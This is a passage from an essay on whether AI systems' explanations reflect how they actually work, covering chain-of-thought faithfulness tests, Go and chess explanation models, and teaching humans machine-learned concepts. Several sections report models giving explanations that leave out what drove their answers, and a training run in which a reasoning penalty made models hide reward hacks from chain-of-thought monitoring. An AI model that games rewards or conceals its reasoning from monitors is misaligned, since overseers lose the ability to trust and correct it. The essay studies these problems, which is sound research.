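Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from how it says it does. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated roughly how large the sum was, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

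Other models also add by methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that captures both a number's size and its place in repeating cycles. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition mechanism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

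Claude's explanation was plausible because its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one. Claude had learned to add and to explain addition, but not to base its explanation on how it adds. The explanation describes a correct way to get 95, so it would help someone check the sum. But it would mislead someone trying to predict which sums Claude gets wrong, because carrying and estimating lead to errors on different sums.

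### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This may be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model takes in its earlier words as it produces the next ones, so the written steps can help cause the answer. But they may omit something that affected it.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a cause and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends it. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the experimenter assumes the hint influenced it and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the Anthropic study,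 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. When the team rewarded models in a way that made them rely more on hints, the models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public, always with hints toward a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. By this measure the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave 82.6 percent overall, and very different results for some hints:

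| What the hint said | Claude as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

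The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the judge may not, so there is no single figure for how often models disclose their reasons. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier one. He attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

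Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with what the hint said, since adding almost any sentence to a question can change a model's answer. These switches count as omissions even though there was nothing to disclose. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead of the hint would show how often this happens.

Operators who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the written reasoning but in 28.6 percent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. These models may simply have learned to give short answers that leave out how they got there, but the operator lacks the information either way.

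A planted hint tests only whether a model's explanation mentions a cause the experimenter already knows. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers yes again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but their explanations were not entirely faithful.

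### Changing the stated reasons

A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part that changed. Young reports that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task, so a model's stated reasoning can be faithful for one kind of question and not another.

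The results of this test can be ambiguous. A model may correct an inserted mistake without writing the correction down, so its answer stays the same even though it was using the reasoning. If the answer does change, the reasoning mattered, but something unwritten may have mattered too. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also relays Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

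Comparing the system's account with its internal computation, as the Anthropic researchers did for addition, answers that objection. But this requires researchers to have already worked out the computation, and so far they have done that for few tasks as complicated as a diagnosis.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Written reasoning is useful for catching reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A developer who finds a model discussing such a trick might be tempted to penalize the discussion. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning in a small training run, separate from any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures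 in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the rate at which hacks were mentioned stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change.

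Anyone who monitored this model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. But the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end of the run, so reading it was worthwhile. A description of a hack in the reasoning is good evidence that one occurred, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that none did, and weaker still if training has penalized the model for mentioning hacks.

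### Training a model to describe itself

Developers can instead train a model to describe its own computations accurately. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing methods to examine what was happening inside a model, then trained the model to describe the findings in ordinary language. The descriptions covered what information a feature encodes, how internal activity affects the output, and which input words influenced an answer.

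After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe some computations they had not seen in training. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This suggests that a model can make some use of its direct access to its own internal state, something a person explaining a choice of stockings apparently could not do.

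The method has a built-in limit. The measurements serve as the answer key, so a model trained this way can learn their mistakes too. A description of one feature or one influential word is also much smaller than the explanation an operator wants, such as why the system thinks this patient will get worse. (Training a model to report things that nobody can measure at all is a harder problem.)

### Explaining moves in Go and chess

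Games are a good place to study explanations of expert decisions, because strong programs can check the moves. Move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, broke a rule players learn as children. AlphaGo gave no explanation for the move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections of that day from Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office. He remembers that he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what the program's plan might be.

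Dharna and colleagues write that "models can now justify their actions, explaining their reasoning in English", citing *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes LoGos, a language model that discusses a Go position in words and then chooses a move. Ma and colleagues first trained it on about ten million positions that KataGo had analyzed. Each example listed a few candidate moves with their likely continuations, followed by the best move. The researchers added 100,000 human comments on games, as well as reasoning about mathematics and code. In a final stage, LoGos wrote its own analyses and received a reward that depended on how highly KataGo ranked the chosen move and how accurately LoGos had estimated the chance of winning, but not on whether the explanation was true.

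LoGos reached roughly professional strength, but its explanations fell well short of its moves. Ma and colleagues asked several top amateur players to judge both:

| Explanation | Move right | Move wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

The players approved 96.5 percent of the moves but only about 55 percent of the explanations. Some explanations misused Go terms, and others were vague enough to fit almost any opening move. The quality of an explanation also seems to have been a poor guide to whether the move was right. In the table, LoGos's move was right in 97 percent of cases when the explanation was correct and 93 percent when it was incorrect, although eight wrong moves are too few to measure the difference well.

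Some of what LoGos writes probably helps it choose its moves. When Ma and colleagues replaced the worked-out examples in the first stage of training with moves alone, the final model scored below 50 percent on their test instead of 88 percent. Learning to write out continuations evidently mattered, but the Go terms around them may contribute much less, since LoGos often played well while getting the terms wrong.

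Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested one of these terms, atari. A move gives atari when it leaves an enemy group with a single empty point beside it, so that the next move could capture the group. They took 1,000 positions in which a certain move gave atari and shifted one stone in each so that the same move no longer did. A version of LoGos they had trained further on Go terms labeled both positions correctly in only 14.6 percent of the pairs. In 58.1 percent, it called the move atari both times.

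The label still correlated with the model's preferences. In the altered positions, the move was a serious mistake. The model clearly preferred one move to another in only about one case in ten. In those cases, it favored the mistaken move 91 percent of the time if it had called that move atari, and 50 percent of the time if it had not. The false label may have been part of the cause, which would make the explanation faithful but wrong. The same misreading of the board could also have produced both the label and the preference. To decide between these, the researchers would have to change the label and see whether the preference follows, which they did not do.

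### Putting a chess program's knowledge into words

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a small language model to the network of the chess program Leela. Unlike LoGos, which had to learn Go itself, QUEEN started from a program that already played well. The researchers first trained only the connections, using questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack a given square, until the language model could read the position from Leela's internal numbers.

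Over seven rounds, Bhaskar and colleagues then taught QUEEN to explain moves. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that would arise after three promising moves. Another language model merged these into one explanation of the original position, including why the alternatives were worse, and QUEEN learned to write the merged version directly. The researchers threw out explanations whose moves Stockfish rated as worse than before. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

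Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and attaches an explanation. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 538 of 1,000 positions that had at least five moves of nearly equal value. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose its move before producing any reasons. A stronger test would be to have QUEEN write its analysis first, then alter that analysis and check whether the move changes.

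QUEEN shares LoGos's weakness with words. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much weaker player, graded the explanations for their use of chess concepts and gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, though it may have favored its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that mistaken names for patterns survive from one round to the next, which would make sense because their filter checks the moves and not the words.

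Some of the engine's knowledge may also be lost when it is put into words. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, call this loss "verbalization debt". They trained two versions of a language model to work with Leela on six tasks, including commentary on games. Both versions received a text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values, and one also received Leela's internal numbers. That version did better on all six tasks, and the gap persisted with a larger language model. So this particular text left out a lot, though a longer and better one might have left out less.

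### When a justification is enough

An explanation may give a good reason to play a move even if it does not describe what caused the system to choose it. If an operator only wants to know whether an answer is right, and can check the reasons without relying on the system, it does not matter whether those reasons led to the answer or were produced afterwards. A chess player can play through the line that QUEEN gives and see whether it wins. She does have to check the whole line, because on tactical puzzles QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6 percent of the time, but the whole line was free of mistakes only 68.8 percent of the time. About a quarter of its good first moves were therefore followed by a line with a mistake in it.

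A justification is not enough to predict how the system will behave in the next case. Suppose a hospital attached a language model to one of the COVID-19 networks that relied on the letter in the corner of the X-ray. The language model might cite a cloudy patch in the lung, and a radiologist might agree that the patch was there and suggested infection. The diagnosis would be well supported, but the network would still fail at a hospital that used a different style of letter. The radiologist could not learn this from the justifications for individual patients, however many of them were sound.

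She also needs to know whether the system could argue just as well for the opposite diagnosis. Most X-rays contain some features that a fluent writer could present as signs of disease and others as reassuring. She can test this by asking the system to argue the opposite case, without telling it which diagnosis she believes. If both arguments pass her checks equally well, she should give neither any weight and judge the system by its record.

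## Can people be taught what the system knows?

An explanation can convince an operator without teaching her anything. She has learned from the system if she can afterwards solve new cases, without its help, that she could not have solved before. The cases must be new because she could get the old ones right from memory. A system that cannot explain its answers may still teach her, since people also learn from well-chosen examples, which is how Michie's experts taught their apprentices.

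### Michie's three grades

Michie made this test the highest of three grades of machine learning in a 1988 paper, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*:

- Weak learning: the system uses examples to do better on later ones.
- Strong learning: the system also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules.
- Ultra-strong learning: people can also put those rules to use, and they do the task better as a result.

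AlphaZero reaches only the weak grade, although no human can beat it. *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive-Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (2021) places computer code in the strong grade because both people and machines can interpret it. Quinlan's chess tree also reached the strong grade, since every test in it was explicit, but the chess master who looked at it learned nothing. Jacobsen's soybean rules may have reached the third grade, though using rules as a reference does not show that someone can diagnose better without them.

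Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tried to measure the third grade in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP* (2018). Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. Participants could not work out one relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. So some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated. In another experiment, people's understanding depended on how complex the rules were and on whether the rules contained intermediate ideas without a meaningful name.

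### Correct rules that made people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* whether such rules can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a game about islands. Players take turns claiming cells and win by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. During practice, some also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned.

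The program's rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player can win in two moves by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. A player can win in three by first making a single pair, which the opponent has to block, in a position where the player can then make two.

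An earlier program had learned equally correct rules without this idea. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move after which your opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning. Anyone who follows this rule has to check every reply. The concept of a pair saves that computation, because a player who knows it can count pairs instead.

People who received short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better on new positions than people who learned by themselves. People whose rules were longer or harder to carry out did significantly worse than those without help. Ai and colleagues call these conditions a "cognitive window", which limits both the complexity of the rule and how much a person must keep track of while applying it. The harmful rules were correct, but presumably people spent their effort on following them and noticed less about the game.

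Giving hospital staff a correct but complicated rule could therefore lead to a worse outcome than their ignoring it. The hospital also can't count on a language model to solve the problem by rewriting the rule in plain English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner decides which examples to ask about.

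### Teaching grandmasters

The island game is small enough for anyone to master. Schut and colleagues tried something much harder when they taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters. All four ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players and held, or had held, world championship titles.

Each grandmaster received three or four of the concepts that had survived the filters for usefulness and novelty, and no two grandmasters received the same ones. The study had three phases:

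1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. He or she saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions, including the continuations it had calculated.
3. He or she solved four new puzzles for each concept.

That makes 24 to 32 different puzzles per player, or 36 to 48 counting the second viewing. Puzzles were assigned randomly to the first or last phase. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

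| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both its stated gain of 6 points and the 44 percent in Schut and colleagues' preprint.) Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 after.

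One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles for the concept behind the bishop maneuver, in which White provokes a pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice possible. Another puzzle for this concept looks quite different: White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to give up a pawn in front of White's own king, which opens up the king in a way players learn to avoid. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, neither the teacher nor the student may be able to put it into words.

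Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues mention puzzle difficulty and overthinking as possible influences, and say that some concepts may be harder to teach. Another of AlphaZero's ideas suggests why some might be. In the example position, Black's king is exposed, and most players would continue the attack by using a rook to capture a pawn near the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the far side of the board. This is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A student who sees this solution learns that the natural attack is wrong here. To recognise other positions where it is wrong, she has to understand why it fails, and the solution doesn't include the moves that refute it.

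It would therefore help if students could play their own move and see AlphaZero's reply, as Schut and colleagues propose for future work. Walter Browne had this advantage against Thompson's table, because he could try a plan, watch it fail and try another. He passed the same kind of test when he won from a position he had not played before.

### What the grandmasters' scores can show

Schut and colleagues had no comparison group for the grandmasters, although when they taught neural networks they had a second student network study random positions. A player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and reply that players at this level already search routinely for unobvious ideas. That is reasonable, but all four grandmasters missed most of the moves in the first phase, so they had room to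 search harder. Giving some grandmasters random positions to study would settle the question.

The small number of puzzles is also a problem. Of the 13 concepts, eight showed gains, two showed losses and three showed no change. If teaching had no effect, and gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains out of ten changes would still happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and call it statistically significant, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 0.12. But the results vary too much between concepts for the standard error to be that small. Calculated from the 13 concepts, it is at least 0.3. The gain is still more likely real than not, but the evidence is weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need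 a larger one.

Finally, the puzzles, the lessons and the answer key all came from AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength would have lost the point. This matters less in chess than elsewhere, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than its students and other programs can check its moves. But KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups in Go, and a student who had learned the same error would get full marks if KataGo's evaluations were the answer key. In medicine, students' answers should be marked against what happened to the patient.

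### Telling men's retinas from women's

A study of retinal photographs avoided this problem because the right answer did not depend on the network. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's, which eye doctors can't do, and used it to get ideas for what doctors might look for.

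The researchers looked at heat maps of where the network responded, and used a technique that alters a photograph until the network rates it as more male or more female. In the more male versions, thick lines like blood vessels appeared, and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, stood out more sharply. The researchers wrote down 14 guesses based on these images, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

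They then measured real retinas without using the network. In 100 new photographs, 9 of the 14 guesses held up, and in another 400, 5 of those 9 held up again. These five were that men's vessels were longer, had more branches, had more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and that the area around the optic disc was darker in men. The second check was necessary because a larger optic disc in men, one of the stronger findings in the first 100 photographs, did not hold up in the 400.

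Then 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs were taught the differences. They first looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation of the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. Afterward they judged 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6 to 65.9 percent correct and the others from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

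Years of experience with retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, which was thought to take long practice. In that study, novices did as well as professionals once they were told which feature to look at. As with the relation in the 2018 experiment, the hard part was finding the rule.

The students' scores can be compared directly with the network's, because an AUC is equivalent to a success rate on pairs like these. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from their own hospital, so it would be right about 73 percent of the time. The best earlier network, trained on more than 500 times as many images, would be right 97 percent of the time. The students came fairly close to Delavari and colleagues' network but were far below the earlier one. Ipek Oruç, who led the research,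 takes the remaining errors as a sign that more differences remain to be found, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

Delavari and colleagues suggest that the students learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network, but a rough calculation makes this doubtful. In the 400 photographs, someone who counted the branching points perfectly would choose correctly in only about 58 percent of pairs. Using all five differences would raise this to about 65 percent if they were independent, but four of them describe the same blood vessels, so the true figure must be lower. Students who scored 66 percent had probably learned something else as well, unless the photographs in their test differed more than those 400. They probably learned it from the practice pairs, because anyone who sees 50 pairs with answers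 can pick up cues that nobody has mentioned. Testing another group that had the practice without the presentation would show how much the five differences contributed.

It is also unclear whether the network itself uses these five differences. This hardly matters to a doctor, because the differences are facts about eyes that she can check without the network.

### What players took from the programs

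Players of several games have been learning from superhuman programs for years, without researchers to design the lessons. In Dharna and colleagues' collection of firsthand accounts, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes how its successor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the opening patterns that human Go players use in the corners of the board, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own. Professionals now study the new patterns, which have become standard in top competitions.

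In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common and improved in quality.

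This is much stronger evidence of improvement than four grandmasters can provide, but weaker evidence of understanding. A professional can improve her openings by memorizing them, and a move that is new in the record of human games may still come from a program she consulted the night before. Because a program judged the moves, players would also score better by imitating programs more closely. A player's understanding should be easier to see when her opponent leaves the memorized pattern with a bad move, because she then has to work out for herself why the move is bad and how to exploit it.

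Poker is a clearer case where copying alone would fail. In 2017 the program Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly by making enormous bets. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls that a professional with $100 in the pot would bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had ignored such bets because they associated them with weak players, who made them for no good reason. According to Brown, the bets work only in the right situations and with a balance of hands that keeps the opponent from telling a bluff from a winning hand. A player who copied only the size of the bets would be playing like a beginner. Professionals have since adopted the bets, which suggests that they learned at least some of the conditions under which they work.

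The same match shows that people can have complete records of what a system did and still not learn enough from them in time. The professionals lost by a wide margin, even though the organizers gave them a list every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day. In normal play they would have seen perhaps a third of those hands.

Markus Zijlstra is an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers before the First World War. He played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without conversation. He learned from the program to abandon his home territory when attacked and push into regions that are easier to defend, which helped him keep up with it for much of a tournament. In other cases, a person understands what the system does and decides against doing it.

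But he did not adopt its opening for Germany, which builds a fleet and leaves the western border weak, so it depends on France not attacking. Zijlstra suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he avoids it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. An operator might reject a system's advice for the same reason, and more teaching or a better explanation would not change her mind, because she would want to take less risk than the advice involves. Anyone testing what people have learned should therefore ask them both what the system would do and what they would do themselves.

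### New words for machine concepts

Ordinary words were enough for Zijlstra to describe what he had learned. AlphaZero's concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues chose to teach them with puzzles partly to avoid having to name them. They note that a truly new concept may require a new term.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) turned this remark into a general proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. (Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.) They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words describe machine concepts poorly. They therefore propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. A useful word would apply in many situations but still convey something precise.

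In a language model, adding a word is a small operation. The model represents each word or piece of a word by a list of numbers, its embedding, which is what the first layer receives. The researchers add one new entry to the vocabulary and collect requests that contain the new word, together with answers that show the intended concept. They then freeze all the model's weights and adjust only the new embedding e. In the simplest version, they choose e to minimize

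−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, e)

where xᵢ is a request that contains the word and yᵢ is an answer that shows the concept. The sum is smallest when the model finds those answers as probable as possible. For example, the requests might ask for a certain kind of answer, using the new word for "long", and the example answers would all be long. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The new word can therefore only call up something that the model was already able to do.

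In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues trained one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made its answers to the same request more varied. A second paper from 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words for flattery, incorrect answers and other concepts, and then asked the model what the new words meant. The model described the word for incorrect answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such a description, the researchers put it into a request in place of the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way.

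Some descriptions that passed this check would not have helped a person, because they contained what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, which are ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. The check therefore shows that a description steers the model, but a person who reads the words in their usual sense may still not understand what the model does.

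These experiments also mostly ran in the easier direction, with the model learning a new word for something people already understand, such as flattery or long answers. To teach people a machine concept, researchers would have to start from something inside the system, such as one of AlphaZero's concept vectors, attach a word to the positions it picks out, and then test the people rather than the model.

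The grandmaster study could be adapted for this. The four players never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept, so each had to sort a dozen or more solutions into groups while trying to understand them. Researchers could give some players the same puzzles labeled with made-up words, one word per concept, and give the other players the puzzles without the words. If the players given the words solved more of the new puzzles, the words would have helped to pass on the concepts, even if nobody could define them.

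## Can a system know things that no human terms express?

Someone who calls a system's knowledge inexpressible may mean that nobody has named it yet, that it takes too long to state, that it has no short summary, or that no human could ever grasp it. Coining a word helps only in the first case, and each claim needs a separate test.

### Four meanings of "inexpressible"

Sometimes a system uses a concept that people have no word for yet. AlphaZero's bishop maneuver has no name, although grandmasters could study examples of it. How much explanation such a concept needs depends on what the listener already knows. Hu (2025) points out in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that one dictionary entry is enough to teach a Chinese speaker the English word "horse", because both languages have the concept. Someone from a culture without horses would need a description of the animal's anatomy and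 behavior. To test whether people can learn an unnamed concept, researchers can show them examples, with or without a made-up label, and see whether they can then handle new cases.

The knowledge may instead be too long to hold in mind. A player can check any one line that a chess program searched, but not all of them. Operators can test for this by dividing the material into parts and giving people paper, time and a way of looking things up. Length is the obstacle if people can verify every part but still can't take in the whole.

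The knowledge may instead consist of many small adjustments that have no short summary. The network that identified patients' race from chest X-rays is a possible example, since no single region or cause explained the result. If it adds up 10,000 faint differences in texture, a sentence naming the ten largest would leave out almost all of what it uses. Researchers can test for this by writing summaries of increasing length and measuring how much of the performance advantage each one preserves. If a few rules recover most of the advantage, a short summary exists. If each further rule recovers only a little more, there may be no short summary, at least in the vocabulary the researchers used.

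Finally, humans might be unable to learn some concepts at all, as a dog presumably cannot learn what a mortgage is. There is no agreed example for humans, and researchers could only test for one indirectly. They would have to show that the knowledge is compact, that people make no progress with good teachers and plenty of time, and that another machine learns it quickly from the same lessons. Even this evidence would not be conclusive, because people might still learn the concept from a better lesson.

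### The human window

Michie and Johnston developed their idea of a "human window" to deal with length and effort. They arrange programs for the same task along a line, from those that mostly calculate to those that mostly remember. Thompson's table is at the remembering end and gives no reasons. An exhaustive search is at the other end, and its reasons fill more pages than anyone could read. The calculation and the memory both suit a human mind only in a band between these ends. A program's place on the line is separate from how well it performs, and programs at either end can play perfectly.

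The idea becomes more precise in the work of van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, who distinguish understanding a procedure from being able to carry it out. They compare four ways to program the ending of queen against rook:

- A table of positions and moves. A person could use it like a telephone directory, but would not understand why any move is right.
- A search through the whole game. A person can understand it, because it needs only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other. Nobody could carry it out.
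- Rules that match types of position with moves.
- Rules that match types of position with intermediate goals, each followed by a short search.

The human window is the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out, and programs built from rules or goals can fall inside it. Intermediate goals save a lot of work because they split a long search into shorter ones, and a search grows exponentially with its depth. If every position offered ten moves, looking 12 moves ahead would mean examining a trillion sequences, while three searches of four moves each would mean examining only 30,000 in total.

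Industrial operators have had trouble both when they couldn't understand an automated system and when they had too much information. In 1975 the Dutch steel company Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill, and output fell. Van Emden and Vellino recount that the operators couldn't understand how the program controlled the line, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working correctly. They learned to stand back, and then failed to intervene when they were needed. The program was only part of the problem, because the new design also enclosed the steel so that the operators couldn't see it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident.

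Michie and Johnston thought that people's mental structures cannot change, so designers must change the machines, even if the machines then perform less well. But what people can follow also depends on what they have learned. In the island game, the concept of a pair turned a laborious rule into an easy one. The loss in performance also varies. The soybean rules in Jacobsen's case were readable and more accurate than his own, while nobody knows how to make perfect play in some chess endings readable at all.

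### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, extended Thompson's backward calculation to endings with six pieces. He found a position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights in which White needs 243 moves of best play just to win a piece safely, whereas a typical tournament game lasts about 40 moves.

The longest win in this ending takes 262 moves to reach checkmate. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, starting the black king on one neighboring square makes the win 141 moves shorter, and starting it on any of three others makes the game a draw. It is hard to find a rule when nearly identical positions can have such different results. ChessBase considers it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the moves.

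Chess endgame tables that cover more pieces contain longer wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. With eight pieces and no pawns, the longest win the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found takes 584 moves.

Experts had even been wrong about the result of one ending. In 1972 John Roycroft, a leading authority on endings, listed king, rook and bishop against king and two knights as a known draw, and most standard works agreed. Stiller found that White wins 96 percent of the positions, in up to 223 moves. The percentage is somewhat inflated because in some random positions White can capture a piece at once. The Latvian player Friedrich Amelung had called the defense hopeless in the early 1900s, but the mathematician and world champion Max Euwe rejected his view.

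Other positions from the same calculations do have short explanations. In one of them, Black's rook is stuck in a corner, because a white bishop guards its only way out and two white knights protect each other. Both kings are far away, and the result depends on which gets there first. If it is Black's turn, White's king gets there first and takes the rook. If it is White's turn, White has to move the bishop, because the king has no free square and moving a knight would lose the other one, and the game is drawn. Stiller calls the longest wins "fairly impenetrable" but notes that humans can sometimes understand positions like this one, where having to move is a disadvantage.

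### Why nobody can rule out a short rule

The longest wins may have short reasons too. That nobody has found any does not prove that there are none.

Mathematicians measure the shortest possible description of something by its Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the data written as a string of bits, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, and |p| is the length of a program p that makes U print x. Finding a shorter program shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. But as Hu explains, no general method can certify that a program is the shortest.

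No program can compute K for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

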